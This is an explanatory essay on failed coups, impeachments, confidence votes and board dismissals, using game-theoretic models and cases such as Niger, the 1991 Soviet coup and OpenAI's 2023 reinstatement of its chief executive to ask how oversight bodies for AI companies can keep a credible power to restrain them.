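# Failed attempts to remove leaders and the design of binding AI oversight

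## What a removal power is and when its use has failed

Many institutions give one group of people the power to remove the person in charge. A parliament can vote a government out, a legislature can impeach a president, and a company's board can dismiss its chief executive. Sometimes the attempt fails because the vote falls short or the board has to take the chief executive back within days. Scholars and practitioners disagree about whether failure strengthens the leader, because his opponents have revealed themselves and lost, or weakens him, because everyone now knows that he has opponents. The question matters for the oversight of companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), since the bodies meant to restrain those companies hold similar powers, which would be a poor restraint if one failed use destroyed them.

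The incumbent is the leader, or the company under that leader, that others are trying to remove or restrain. An overseer is a person or body with formal power to remove or restrain the incumbent, such as a board, a legislature or a regulator. A removal attempt is an overt act, lawful or not, meant to end the incumbent's hold on office; talk of removal does not count. A threat is credible if the incumbent expects the overseer to carry it out because doing so would be worthwhile for the overseer. A board may have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive but pose no credible threat if most of the company's engineers would leave as a result.

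### Coups, impeachments, confidence votes and dismissals

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal, overt move by soldiers or other members of the state's own elite to unseat the chief executive. They set no minimum number of deaths, and observe that most coups are bloodless. They also leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them as an excuse for repression. This exclusion matters for studying what follows coup attempts, because a ruler who wants to purge the army of real or suspected opponents can announce a plot first. A researcher who counted the announcement as an attempt would conclude that attempts cause purges.

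In a coup attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, mutinous soldiers attacked sites in the capital, Niamey, and tried to enter the presidential palace, but the presidential guard pushed them back. According to a diplomatic source cited in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026), the guard then retook the air base with Russian help, and several mutineers died.

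Impeachment is a legal procedure for charging a president with serious wrongdoing and removing him if the charge holds. A legislature normally opens the case and decides it, and the decision usually requires a larger majority than ordinary laws need. In some countries a court must also confirm the result. Opening a case can be far easier than winning it. In Albania, for example, a quarter of the legislature's members can open one. Abebe (2022) explains in *Removal of Presidents* that constitution drafters often keep this first step easy so that a minority can draw public attention to a president's failings even when removal is unlikely. Some impeachments therefore achieve what their sponsors wanted without removing the president.

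A vote of no confidence needs no charge. In a parliamentary system the government holds office only while parliament supports it, and parliament can withdraw that support because it dislikes the government's policies. Members may hesitate where a successful vote could lead to the dissolution of parliament, because they would put their own seats at risk (International IDEA, *Government Formation and Removal Mechanisms*, 2017). Parliamentary democracies have also been making the procedure harder to use, according to *The vote of no confidence* (2022). Prime ministers can also threaten parliament by tying a particular policy to the government's survival. *The Vote of Confidence in Parliamentary Democracies* (Huber 1996) models this tactic formally. Losing a vote that the prime minister has called in this way is different from defeating a challenge.

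A board's dismissal of a chief executive is legally the simplest of these acts. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, the board directs the business, and officers serve for terms set by the bylaws or the board. Shareholders who want to remove the chief executive generally have to act through the directors. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) summarises a case in which shareholders adopted a bylaw that let them remove officers over the board's objection, and a Delaware court struck it down. But holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove directors, with or without cause, so a board that dismisses a popular chief executive may be removed by shareholders who prefer the chief executive.

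### What counts as failure

An attempt to remove a leader succeeds if the incumbent leaves office for good and fails outright if the incumbent never leaves. Reinstatement is an intermediate outcome in which the incumbent loses the post and then regains it, as Sam Altman did at OpenAI within days of his dismissal in November 2023. Some incumbents survive an attempt but lose office later.

The boundary between removal and reinstatement is partly a convention. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. After the fighting in Niamey, they entered the attempt in their public dataset the same day and gave themselves a week to code the outcome. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed under the seven-day rule because its leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. A week works for military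 coups, since soldiers tend to learn quickly whether they hold the capital, but it is less suitable for companies, where investors and lawyers may need a month or more to reverse a dismissal. A definition that covers both has to be looser and count an attempt as failed if the incumbent keeps the office or regains it within weeks or months.

Gorbachev's case also shows that whether a leader counts as having survived an attempt can depend on how long afterward one checks. He was back in office before the end of August but resigned in December, so an observer writing in September would have counted him as a survivor. A later fall like this is hard to interpret, because the attempt may have gradually weakened the leader, or the weakness that encouraged the attempt may have been enough to bring the leader down without it.

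### What "stronger" can mean

People who call a leader stronger after he survives a removal attempt may mean that he will now stay in office longer, that he has more control over appointments, that the public or the staff supports him more, or that the people who could have stopped him are weaker than before. One of these can be true without the others, as a hypothetical case shows.

A shipping company's board votes four to three to dismiss its chief executive, who had expected to serve another six years. The captains threaten to leave, and after nine days the board reinstates her. Under the settlement, the four directors who voted to dismiss her resign, and a committee of the company's lenders takes over from her the job of choosing the finance director and head of safety. Staff support for her rises from 55 to 80 per cent. Two years later, she leaves after the lenders lose patience over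 an unrelated debt.

Her tenure was shorter than she had expected and she had less control over appointments, but her support rose. The board was weaker because it had lost the four members willing to act, while the lenders gained a say for the first time. The attempt would look like a disaster for oversight if we measured only her popularity, and like a delayed success if we measured only her tenure. Tenure is the easiest of these to measure but probably not the most important for oversight, since a leader who heeds the board for twenty years is under more restraint than one who heeds nobody for two.

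### What makes oversight binding

Oversight binds an incumbent who changes course because the power exists, and it goes on binding only if the power survives being used. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, writes about states and not companies, but his account of deterrence gives the first of these conditions an exact form. The deterrent value of a threatened punishment is proportional to a difference:

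P(punishment if the other side misbehaves) − P(punishment if it behaves)

If the two probabilities are equal, the threat deters nothing, however terrible the punishment.

Removal adds a complication because the overseer may try and fail. Suppose a board would try to remove its chief executive with probability 0.6 if he hid a failed safety test and 0.1 if he did not, and half of such attempts would succeed. His risk of losing the job is 0.30 if he hides the test and 0.05 if he does not, and the difference of 0.25 restrains him. Suppose an attempt then fails, and he learns that the board will act and that he can beat it. If the chance of an attempt after misconduct rises to 0.8 while the chance of success falls to 0.2, his risk from misconduct is 0.16. If the board remains as fair-minded as before, his risk from good conduct is 0.02, and the difference falls to 0.14. If the failed attempt instead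 leaves the board so hostile that it would try to remove him with probability 0.6 even when he behaves, his risk from good conduct is 0.12, and the difference is only 0.04.

These numbers are invented, and with different ones the difference could rise. A board that everyone had expected to do nothing might gain more from showing that it will act than it loses from showing that it can be beaten. But the arithmetic shows that an overseer can lose as much influence by being hostile as by being defeated, which is easy to miss when overseers are described only as strong or weak. Myerson makes a similar point about states, that an adversary who expects no restraint in return for giving way may rationally prefer to fight at once.

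Whether a removal power survives a failed attempt depends partly on the law and partly on the people who hold it. A legislature keeps the same constitutional power after an impeachment vote fails. A board also keeps its legal power, but if the dissenting directors resigned to end the dispute, the chief executive's friends may now hold their seats.

An AI oversight body is any body with formal power to restrain a company that builds or sells AI systems. It may be the company's board, a trust with the right to appoint directors, or a public regulator. Most such bodies would sooner stop a model (a trained AI system) or fine the company than remove a person. A regulator does not employ the chief executive, and if shareholders of Delaware companies cannot simply give themselves the right to remove officers, an outside agency would presumably need a statute to get it. Removal would also not be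 the obvious first step, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous under the next chief executive. An order to withdraw the model deals with the danger directly, and a fine makes the risk less profitable. Both penalties can also be scaled, for example by halting one model for a month, while a dismissal cannot.

Failure also looks different in these cases. The company keeps selling the model in defiance of the order, persuades a court to suspend the order, or pays the fine and carries on. The history of failed removals only partly applies to such powers, but it can inform their design because it concerns the same basic situation, in which an incumbent has tested an overseer and won.

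### Where the comparison breaks down

Coup plotters are not overseers in the sense defined above, because they have weapons but no formal power. If they lose, they can expect prison or worse, and the ruler who defeats them can use the same force against anyone he suspects. By contrast, a president who survives impeachment in a working democracy cannot jail the legislators who voted against him, and a reinstated chief executive can fire staff but usually not directors.

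Presidents facing removal have an interest in blurring the distinction between lawful removal and a coup. Donald Trump called his impeachment a coup, and Bill Clinton's defenders had said the same of his twenty years earlier. Whittington (2021), in *Is Presidential Impeachment Like a Coup?*, rejects the comparison on grounds that also separate impeachment from other lawful removals. The American Constitution requires Congress to charge the president with identifiable offences, which a vote of no confidence does not require, and the vice-president takes over, so Congress does not choose the successor. Whittington concedes that the distinction weakens as legislators stretch the grounds towards general fitness for office, because they are then repeating a judgment that voters have already made.

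A board has no such constraints. It is an employer, it can act on a loss of trust that it never explains, and in Delaware it fills the vacancy itself unless the bylaws provide otherwise. It also works in private, which makes the corporate record much worse than the political one. *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018* (Gentry, Harrison and colleagues, 2021) compared three earlier datasets and found correlations of only 0.43 to 0.62 in how they classified dismissals. Companies often describe a forced exit as voluntary to protect the departing executive's severance pay. Researchers who cannot agree on whom boards have fired can know very little about the attempts that boards abandoned before any announcement. Coups are easier to see and provide the largest body of evidence, although their setting least resembles a company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups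 and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* counts more than 490 since 1950, failed and successful.

### The selection problem

Even good records would leave a selection problem. Leaders who face removal attempts differ from leaders who do not, and those who survive the attempts differ from those who are removed, in ways that also affect what happens next. Similarly, people who have had heart surgery die sooner, on average, than people who have not, but it would be a mistake to blame the surgery, because the patients were already ill.

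Niger shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of a failed coup from trends that preceded it. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), the coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou links the August attempt to a war against jihadist groups that was going badly and to anger among the junior officers and soldiers fighting it. Troops at one garrison had mutinied in 2025 over living conditions and supplies, and had detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. By then the country's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, was already well into what political scientists call personalisation, the shift of control over appointments, security forces and decisions from a ruling group to one leader. In 2025 he became transitional president, which extended military rule to at least 2030, and the regime dissolved the political parties. Officers with personal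 ties to him rose to sensitive posts. If Tchiani is all-powerful a year after the attempt, someone who looks only at events since 29 August 2026 might attribute this to the failed coup, even though the concentration of power started long before it. If he is gone, they might blame the coup for a fall that the war had made likely anyway.

A similar selection effect applies to elected presidents. Abebe notes that removal proceedings tend to begin, and to succeed, when the president lacks support in the legislature or the president's own party has split. A president who survives them probably had more allies than the challengers expected, and those allies will keep helping afterwards. In companies, poor performance makes dismissal more likely, though the studies that Gentry and colleagues review disagree about how much. A chief executive who returns is likely someone the staff or investors thought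 they could not replace. In each case, the survivor's later strength may predate the attempt at removal.

Researchers can narrow the problem by comparing leaders who survived an attempt with similar leaders who faced none, or by studying attempts whose outcome depended on luck. Neither method captures the cases in which a removal power worked best, where the incumbent changed course for fear of removal. The overseer then had no reason to attempt removal, so these cases are missing from the record of attempts.

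## Why a threat of removal restrains a leader, and how an attempt collapses

The record of attempts leaves out the threats that worked, so scholars study those threats mainly through models. In an influential 2009 model of dictatorship by the political scientist Milan Svolik, a ruler has agreed to share power with his allies, the generals and ministers who put him in office and keep him there. No court will enforce the agreement. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) traces much of the instability of dictatorships to this lack of an enforcer. If the ruler takes more than his share, the allies must either put up with it or rebel.

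Rulers have good reason to fear a rebellion by their allies. *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga, 2013) cites Svolik's count of 303 dictators who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32.

### Power taken in small steps

In each round of Svolik's model, the ruler first decides whether to take a little more power than he agreed to, perhaps by giving a cousin command of a garrison. His allies cannot observe his intentions and see only an ambiguous sign, since the cousin may have been the best officer for the job. They then decide whether to rebel. If he has taken more power and they don't rebel, he starts the next round slightly stronger, and a rebellion is slightly less likely to succeed.

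To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a suspicious sign appears 70 per cent of the time when the ruler has grabbed power and 20 per cent of the time when he has not. His allies rebel whenever they see the sign, and 60 per cent of rebellions succeed. His risk of losing office in any round is then 42 per cent if he grabs power and 12 per cent if he does not. The added risk of 30 percentage points restrains him, as in Myerson's account of deterrence.

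The 0.12 is the drawback of this arrangement, because the allies will sometimes overthrow a ruler who kept his word. They cannot avoid this by giving him the benefit of the doubt, since a ruler who expected that could grab power whenever an innocent explanation was available.

The restraint lasts only while rebellion is a realistic option. Suppose a rebellion by the allies starts with a 60 per cent chance of success, each unpunished power grab lowers that chance by five points, and the allies will rebel only if it is above 40 per cent. After four grabs the chance is down to 40 per cent, and the ruler can take the rest of the power openly because the allies would not rebel even if they caught him. Svolik calls a regime past this point an established autocracy, and one in which the allies can still threaten the ruler a contested autocracy.

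A leader can also escape control when his supporters need him more than he needs them. Gehlbach and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a leader facing a challenger asks two supporters for help. He survives if both help and falls if neither does. If only one helps, his chance of survival depends on his own strength. Suppose each supporter gains 100 if the leader survives and loses 60 by helping. If the leader survives 30 per cent of the time with one helper, a supporter who helps alone gains an expected 30 but loses 60, so neither will help alone. The two can therefore credibly agree to abandon him if he cheats either of them. If he survives 70 per cent of the time with one helper, a supporter who helps alone gains an expected 70 and loses 60. Each supporter then helps him whatever the other does and however badly he has treated them.

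The weaker leader can cheat one supporter and keep the other's help if each sees only her own reward. A council or legislature in which both learn how he has treated them prevents this. It can also benefit the leader, because supporters who trust him to reward them will defend him, so a ruler of middling strength may gain by creating a body that could bring him down. But Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that rulers drop such institutions once the balance of power has shifted markedly in their favour. A council helps the allies carry out a threat only if they are already strong enough to make it.

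Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, objects that the secrecy in Svolik's model does not fit how most dictators remove their rivals. Saddam Hussein, for example, announced the names of suspect officers in front of their colleagues, and Kim Jong-un dismissed his powerful uncle at a party meeting. It is puzzling that a ruler's allies allow a purge they can see happening. In Sudduth's model, they compare their chance of overthrowing the ruler now with their chance after the purge. Suppose their chance is 30 per cent today because they are temporarily disorganised, and would recover to 60 per cent if the ruler left them alone. He can purge them until their future chance is also 30 per cent, because they would gain nothing by rebelling early. If their chance today were already 60 per cent, the same purge would provoke an immediate coup.

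Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, seems to have misjudged this in 1999 when he dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters controlled the main state buildings within 17 hours. Sudduth's model implies that dictators should purge when the danger of a coup is low, though one would expect the opposite if purges were mainly a response to danger. It also implies that better information may not save an overseer, because the allies in the model choose to wait even when they can see the leader's actions perfectly well. In Svolik's model, by contrast, allies lose control because they cannot see those actions clearly.

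On both accounts, older regimes should be safer. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) reports figures for about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021 that fit this. The average regime was 5.7 years old in years with a successful coup, 11.5 in years with a failed one and 16.9 in years with none. However, this pattern would also arise if weak regimes fell early and only strong ones survived. Part of the gap may also be an artefact, since a successful coup can reset a regime's recorded age.

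### When an attempt is worth making

The 40 per cent in the example above can be worked out from what the overseer stands to gain and lose. Let V be the gain from removing the incumbent, compared with leaving things as they are, and let L be the loss if the attempt fails, including anything the incumbent does in revenge. Let c be the cost of acting at all, such as legal fees or a period of disorder, which the overseer pays whatever the outcome. If the chance of success is p, the expected gain from an attempt is

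pV − (1 − p)L − c

Acting pays when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p(V + L) > L + c, and therefore

p > (L + c) / (V + L)

The right-hand side is the success threshold, the lowest chance of success at which using a power is worth its cost and risk. With V = 100, L = 50 and c = 10, it is 60/150, or 0.40. An overseer with a 45 per cent chance of success would act, but one with a 35 per cent chance would not. An incumbent who knows these figures has nothing to fear from the second overseer, even if the law allows that overseer to act. Baker and colleagues use the same calculation for someone deciding whether to join a coup, but they leave out the cost c, which would lower the threshold here to a third.

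The threshold depends a lot on how much the overseer wants the incumbent gone. The threshold falls to 0.24 if V doubles to 200, and rises to 0.75 if the misconduct is minor and removal is worth only 30. A threat of removal is therefore most credible against the worst misconduct and barely credible against the small transgressions that let a ruler escape control in Svolik's model. This is one argument for also giving overseers smaller penalties, which they have less to lose by using.

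An overseer can also lose by doing nothing. Musharraf would have lost his command if he had accepted his dismissal. If inaction would leave the overseer 30 worse off, the numerator drops by 30 and the threshold in the original example falls from 0.40 to 0.20. An incumbent who convinces his opponents that he will ruin them anyway therefore gives them a reason to act while their chances are still poor.

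*When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) applies similar reasoning to coup statistics. Plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the share of coups that succeed reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward, not how strong the regimes are. This could explain why the success rate has stayed near one half while attempts have become rarer. In the data that Baker and colleagues use, a coup succeeded in 376 of the 839 country-years with an attempt, or 45 per cent. If Capozza is right, a steady success rate is not evidence that leaders are as vulnerable as ever. They may have become much harder to remove, with their opponents trying less often. The argument assumes that plotters can judge their chances. If they tend to be overconfident, their actual success rate is lower than the chance of success they think they need.

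### What observers learn from a failure

Before an attempt, nobody knows exactly how strong the incumbent is. Suppose half of all leaders are strong and half are weak, and attempts succeed 20 per cent of the time against strong leaders and 70 per cent of the time against weak ones. An overseer who cannot tell which kind of leader she faces has a 45 per cent chance of success. This is just above the threshold of 40 per cent, so her threat is credible.

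Now suppose an attempt fails. Out of 100 such attempts, 50 would be against strong leaders, and 40 of those would fail. The other 50 would be against weak leaders, and 15 of those would fail. Strong leaders thus account for 40 of the 55 failures, and the probability that this leader is strong rises from 50 to about 73 per cent. The chance that a second attempt would succeed is

0.73 × 0.20 + 0.27 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34

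This is below the threshold, so the threat is no longer credible. The overseer's stakes are the same as before, and her legal powers and complaint against the incumbent may be too. Only people's beliefs about his strength have changed. A second failure would lower the chance to about 0.26.

People learn this much only because strong leaders are more likely to survive. Suppose instead that everybody knows fog grounded the plotters' aircraft. The attempt would have failed against a weak leader too, so people learn nothing from it about whether this leader is strong or weak. The odds stay even and the chance of success stays at 0.45. The incumbent has an interest in denying that he was lucky, and his opponents in blaming the fog. An honest public account of why an attempt failed could therefore greatly affect whether anyone takes the next threat seriously.

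But even a failure that everyone blames on bad luck can end the threat if the incumbent retaliates. If he punishes his opponents harshly enough to raise the overseer's expected loss in another failed attempt from 50 to 64, the threshold rises to just over 0.45, and she will no longer try, although she is as likely to succeed as before. If the expected loss rises to 90, the threshold rises to about 0.53.

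*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little, 2017) combines learning of this kind with the problem of getting people to act together. In its model, army officers want to join a coup only if other officers do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, every officer knows that it is fairly strong and that the others know this too. They may then never rebel again, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others not to. The model also has other equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that nobody gains by departing from alone, and in some of them officers do rebel later, so surviving an attempt does not guarantee a leader lasting safety.

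The calculation above also treats a leader's strength as permanent, but a lost war or a recession can make a strong leader weak. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-five chance that the leader's strength is reset, with high and low equally likely. What people learned from the failed attempt gradually goes out of date, and the chance of success rises back above 0.40 after four years. Under this assumption, a failed attempt suspends the power to remove a leader but does not destroy it. Koga similarly argues that a failed coup temporarily reduces the ability of a regime's elite to coordinate against the dictator. But a leader can use that time to get rid of the people who would have made the next attempt, in which case waiting does not restore the threat.

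### How an attempt collapses while under way

During an attempt, the chance of success, treated as fixed until now, also depends on people's estimates of it, because they join the side they expect to win. This is the central argument of *Seizing Power* (2014), political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, which draws on fieldwork in Ghana and a dataset covering 1950 to 2000. Singh thinks that most officers care more about ending up on the winning side, and about not having to fight other soldiers, than about who governs. According to the review in War on the Rocks, he rejects the common views that a coup is a battle won by the stronger force or a violent election won by the more popular side.

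He models their choice as a battle of the sexes game, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. In this game, two people would rather do the same thing than different things, but they disagree about what to do. The version below uses invented payoffs for two colonels. Colonel A would prefer the coup to succeed and Colonel B would prefer the ruler to survive, but the worst outcome for both is shooting at each other. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

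| | B joins the coup | B stays with the ruler |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins the coup** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A stays with the ruler** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If A thinks that B will join with probability q, joining is worth 3q to A and staying is worth 2(1 − q). A therefore joins only if q is above 0.4. The same calculation for B gives a threshold of 0.6. So A will sit out a coup he favours if he thinks B is unlikely to join, and B will help overthrow a ruler he likes if he is fairly sure that A will join. Both joining and both staying are stable outcomes, so we can't predict the result from the two men's preferences alone.

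Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. They bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already changed sides, according to the review in Australian Outlook, and Singh calls this "making a fact". Private messages do this poorly. If a plotter telephones A to say that B has joined, A has to wonder whether this is true and whether B has heard the same about him. With a radio broadcast, every listener knows that the others are listening too, which game theorists call common knowledge. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh draws on Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge. A false announcement that the army has taken power may become true within an hour because officers believe it.

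An attempt can collapse just as quickly when a public signal suggests it will fail. The Soviet plotters of August 1991, to whom Singh devotes a chapter, included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. Gennady Yanayev, who had declared himself acting president, appeared at their televised press conference with visibly shaking hands. That evening the state news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, standing on a tank and calling for resistance. Commanders across the country could see that the outcome was still undecided, and could assume that other commanders saw this too.

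The plotters' rank matters because it affects how easily they can shape expectations. Singh distinguishes senior commanders from the middle and lower ranks and finds that higher-ranking plotters are more likely to succeed. A general can call the other generals to a meeting and present the coup as the army's decision, while a sergeant has to capture something visible before anyone will take him seriously. Singh's finding is hard to explain if coups are battles, since generals at headquarters rarely command tanks in person. Capozza similarly holds that success rates are highest for the actors with the least firepower. But the correlation does not prove that rank itself causes success, because generals may wait to act until they know that most of the army agrees with them. Very senior plotters can also fail, as the Soviet case shows.

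Baker and colleagues' figures on the breadth of support for coups are consistent with Singh's account but do not prove it. Attempts succeeded in 71 of the 82 country-years with a broadly supported coup attempt (87 per cent), in 55 per cent of the 559 in between, and in none of the 198 classed as narrow conspiracies. Broad support may cause success, but people also join once success looks likely, as Singh would predict. Labelling probably also helps explain why no conspiracy succeeded, since a plot that the police uncover early is more likely to be recorded as a conspiracy than one that captures the palace.

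Their model does show that a small difference can separate total revolt from total quiet. Each potential participant gets a slightly different private impression of the regime's strength, defined as the share of them who would have to join for the regime to fall. When these impressions are nearly exact, everyone joins if the share is below b/(1 + b), where b is the gain from success divided by the loss from failure, and nobody joins if it is above. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 50, b is 2 and the cut-off is two-thirds, so everyone joins if 65 per cent are needed and nobody joins if 70 per cent are needed.

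Real coups are messier than this, partly because people misjudge the regime and each other. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments give only limited support to this way of predicting behaviour. Theories that assume people reason only a few steps ahead about what others will do often fit the results better.

Boix and Svolik would put less weight on beliefs. In their account, a threat to rebel is credible because the allies have real opportunities to rebel, not because they expect the same thing of one another. If so, a better broadcast will not rescue a weak group of plotters. The disagreement may be partly about which cases to look at. What officers think about other officers matters little when a regime is so weak that any serious attempt would topple it, or so strong that none could. Singh's account can explain the most in the cases between these, where either side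 could win.

Legislatures and company boards have an advantage over coup plotters here because they can count votes. Directors can confirm that they have a majority before they announce anything. But winning the vote doesn't ensure that staff, investors and lenders will go along with the decision. Getting their support is harder, and a board has to plan for that too. Those people also want to avoid being on the losing side, so they look for public signs of what everyone else will do, such as the letter that most of OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 demanding Altman's return.

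### When everyone waits for someone else

Singh's colonels hold back because they fear acting alone. People may also hold back because they hope someone else will act so they don't have to. Economists call this free riding, and it suggests that a large group of powerful allies may resist a ruler's power grabs less than a small group would.

Suppose any one ally can stop a power grab by objecting to it. Every ally gains 100 if the grab is stopped, but each objector gives up 20. If the ruler has only one ally, that ally will always object. With two allies, each is tempted to leave it to the other. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each objects 80 per cent of the time, so the grab goes unopposed 4 per cent of the time. With ten allies, each objects only about 16 per cent of the time, and the grab goes unopposed about 17 per cent of the time. Adding allies who could stop the ruler therefore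 makes it less likely that any of them will, although in this example the chance that nobody objects never rises above 20 per cent, however many allies there are.

In autocracies since 1946, party officials have attempted fewer coups where the army was strong, and officers have attempted fewer where the ruling party was strong. Party officials have attempted more coups where the army relied heavily on armoured vehicles, which make it harder for soldiers to stage a coup. This makes sense if party officials usually wait for the army to act, and attempt a coup themselves when the army is unlikely to.

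There are at least two other explanations for why coups are less common where parties and armies are strong. Each group may hold back out of distrust rather than free riding, because it suspects that the other would side with the ruler. Or the two groups together may have restrained the ruler so well that neither needed to attempt a coup.

Capozza challenges the free-rider argument more directly. The argument depends on bystanders being safe, but the winners of a coup often purge those who failed to help them. An officer who expects a purge has a reason to commit early, and in Capozza's account, fence-sitters do so instead of waiting for others. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters recruit, until they become so frightening that nobody wants to put them in power.

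Allies who together could defeat a leader may also leave him in place because they fear what would follow. Gehlbach and colleagues discuss a model of ruling groups in which any set of members can eliminate the rest if it has more power than they do. Suppose five members have power 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The first four have 22 between them, enough to eliminate the strongest. But once he is gone, the members with 3, 4 and 5 have 12 together and can eliminate the member with 10. He expects this, so he refuses to join, and the others are too weak to remove the strongest member without him. The researchers who built the model compare this to the Soviet leadership, which tolerated Stalin while he lived and eliminated his security chief, Lavrentii Beria, soon after he died.

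Company directors are not shot for joining a failed attempt, which should make joining less frightening. But they are usually not purged for abstaining either, which removes the pressure that Capozza describes, so free riding may be a bigger problem on boards than in juntas. A director usually receives only a small part of the benefit of removing a bad chief executive, while she personally bears the lawsuits and the damage to her reputation. If her share of the gain is worth 20 instead of 100, and her loss and costs stay at 50 and 10, she would need a 60/70, or about 86 per cent, chance of success before an attempt was worth it to her, compared with 40 per cent if the whole benefit were hers.

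## What dictators do after surviving a coup

Since 1945 there have been about seven coup attempts a year, and half of them have failed, according to *The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022). Nearly three-quarters of all attempts took place in dictatorships. Researchers long paid little attention to the failures. One well-known study excluded them on the ground that there is no such thing as "half a coup", according to *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha, 2019). Most of the statistical work on the aftermath of failed coups dates from the past decade, and its findings conflict on whether failure leads to tighter control or to reform.

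### Control over the army and the party

Joan Timoneda, Abel Escribà-Folch and John Chin have made the fullest case that failed coups strengthen dictators. Habtom (2023) summarizes their reasons in *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders*. A failed coup shows the ruler where the threats are and which allies he can rely on, leads his remaining allies to rally around him, and deters other challengers by revealing his strength.

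Allies who stayed out of a failed coup may rally round the ruler even though he is about to take power from them, because they have just seen that a rival faction could seize the state and throw them out. A new presidential guard would reduce their influence but protect their posts, so they may accept it. The three researchers concede that the deterrent effect is less certain, since many coups fail through bad luck.

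*The Rush to Personalize* tests its argument with a score from 0 to 1 for how far one man controls a dictatorship. Four of the score's eight indicators concern the security forces: whether the dictator personally controls them, has a paramilitary force or guard loyal only to him, promotes officers for loyalty, and has officers arrested or killed without trial. The other four concern civilian politics: whether he controls appointments to high office, has created a party to support him, chooses its executive committee, and can count on that committee to approve his decisions (or has no committee at all). The data cover 114 countries from 1946 to 2010. Powell and Thyne's list of coups includes 139 failed attempts in these dictatorships, while a newer dataset called Colpus includes 176, according to the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*. The two lists differ enough that the researchers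 ran their main tests on both.

The average dictator's score rises by 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year in which he survives one. In the researchers' month-by-month model, the score falls from 0.385 three years before a failed coup to 0.366 at the time of the coup, then rises to 0.497 within 24 months and levels off in the third year. That rise of 0.131 is about half the standard deviation across all the dictatorships in the data, which is large but not enough to turn a typical junta into one-man rule. For comparison, Vladimir Putin's score rose from 0.541 to 0.606 over the 2000s, when he faced no coup attempt.

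Most of the increase comes from the security forces. With Colpus data, a failed coup raises a separate score for control over them by 0.128, or by 0.083 when the score excludes purges, so purges don't explain the whole result. The score for control over the party rises by only 0.042, which could easily be chance. Among the individual indicators in the appendix, promoting officers for loyalty changes the most, but it has three levels and most of the others have two, which makes its change look bigger. Dictators also take more control over appointments to high office. Serving members of the security forces took part in more than 96 per cent of coup attempts since 1946, so a ruler who wants to prevent the next attempt has good reason to start with them.

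Siaka Stevens of Sierra Leone did this within weeks. In March 1971, soldiers attacked his residence and the army's commander, John Bangura, announced a coup on the radio. The army was split until its third-in-command denounced the coup in a broadcast and other senior officers arrested Bangura. Five days after the attack, the first of several hundred Guinean troops arrived to protect Stevens. He paid his loyal soldiers to accept the Guineans and give up their own weapons. Eleven days after the attack, he proposed a new paramilitary force, saying it would save money. By the end of April, a new constitution had made him executive president. His score rose from 0.251 to 0.585.

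A rise after a failed coup may have other causes, so the researchers used a synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the coup. This method averages cases in which the event did not happen, weighted so that the average follows the same path as the affected cases up to the event. The average after that point is the estimate. The affected cases were 23 dictators who survived a coup, with no successful coup in the three years before or after. The comparison cases came from 39 dictators who fell to a coup without having survived one. The researchers reasoned that luck partly decides how coups end, so both groups had been about equally likely to face one. They then assigned the comparison group an imaginary failed coup. Twelve months after the event, the real survivors' average score was 0.06 higher than the comparison group's weighted average.

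They also checked whether dictators use any attack as a pretext. If so, failed assassinations should have the same effect as failed coups. But assassins are usually few and often outsiders, so a ruler learns little about his generals from a failed attempt on his life, and they have little reason to fear for their posts. In the appendix, scores fall sharply after failed assassinations and then recover slowly, and they dip slightly after civil wars begin. This is good evidence against the pretext theory. The sharp fall is puzzling, though, because the researchers' argument predicts only that scores won't rise. It suggests that averages of this kind can move for reasons nobody has identified.

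The effect is weaker over the long run. Across the full period, the estimated increase shrinks to between 0.04 and 0.06 once the models include controls, and is at best marginally significant. The remaining allies may slowly win back some influence. Scores also tend to rise the longer any dictator is in office, so rulers who never faced a coup may gradually catch up. If so, a failed coup brings forward a concentration of power that would have happened anyway.

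### Gaddafi after 1975

Muammar Gaddafi's Libya fits the argument closely because he seemed to be giving up power before the failed coup. He and other young officers overthrew the monarchy in 1969, and he ruled as chairman of a twelve-officer Revolutionary Command Council. In 1972 he handed the premiership to another council member. In 1974 he gave up his remaining administrative duties to work on revolutionary theory, though he remained commander-in-chief.

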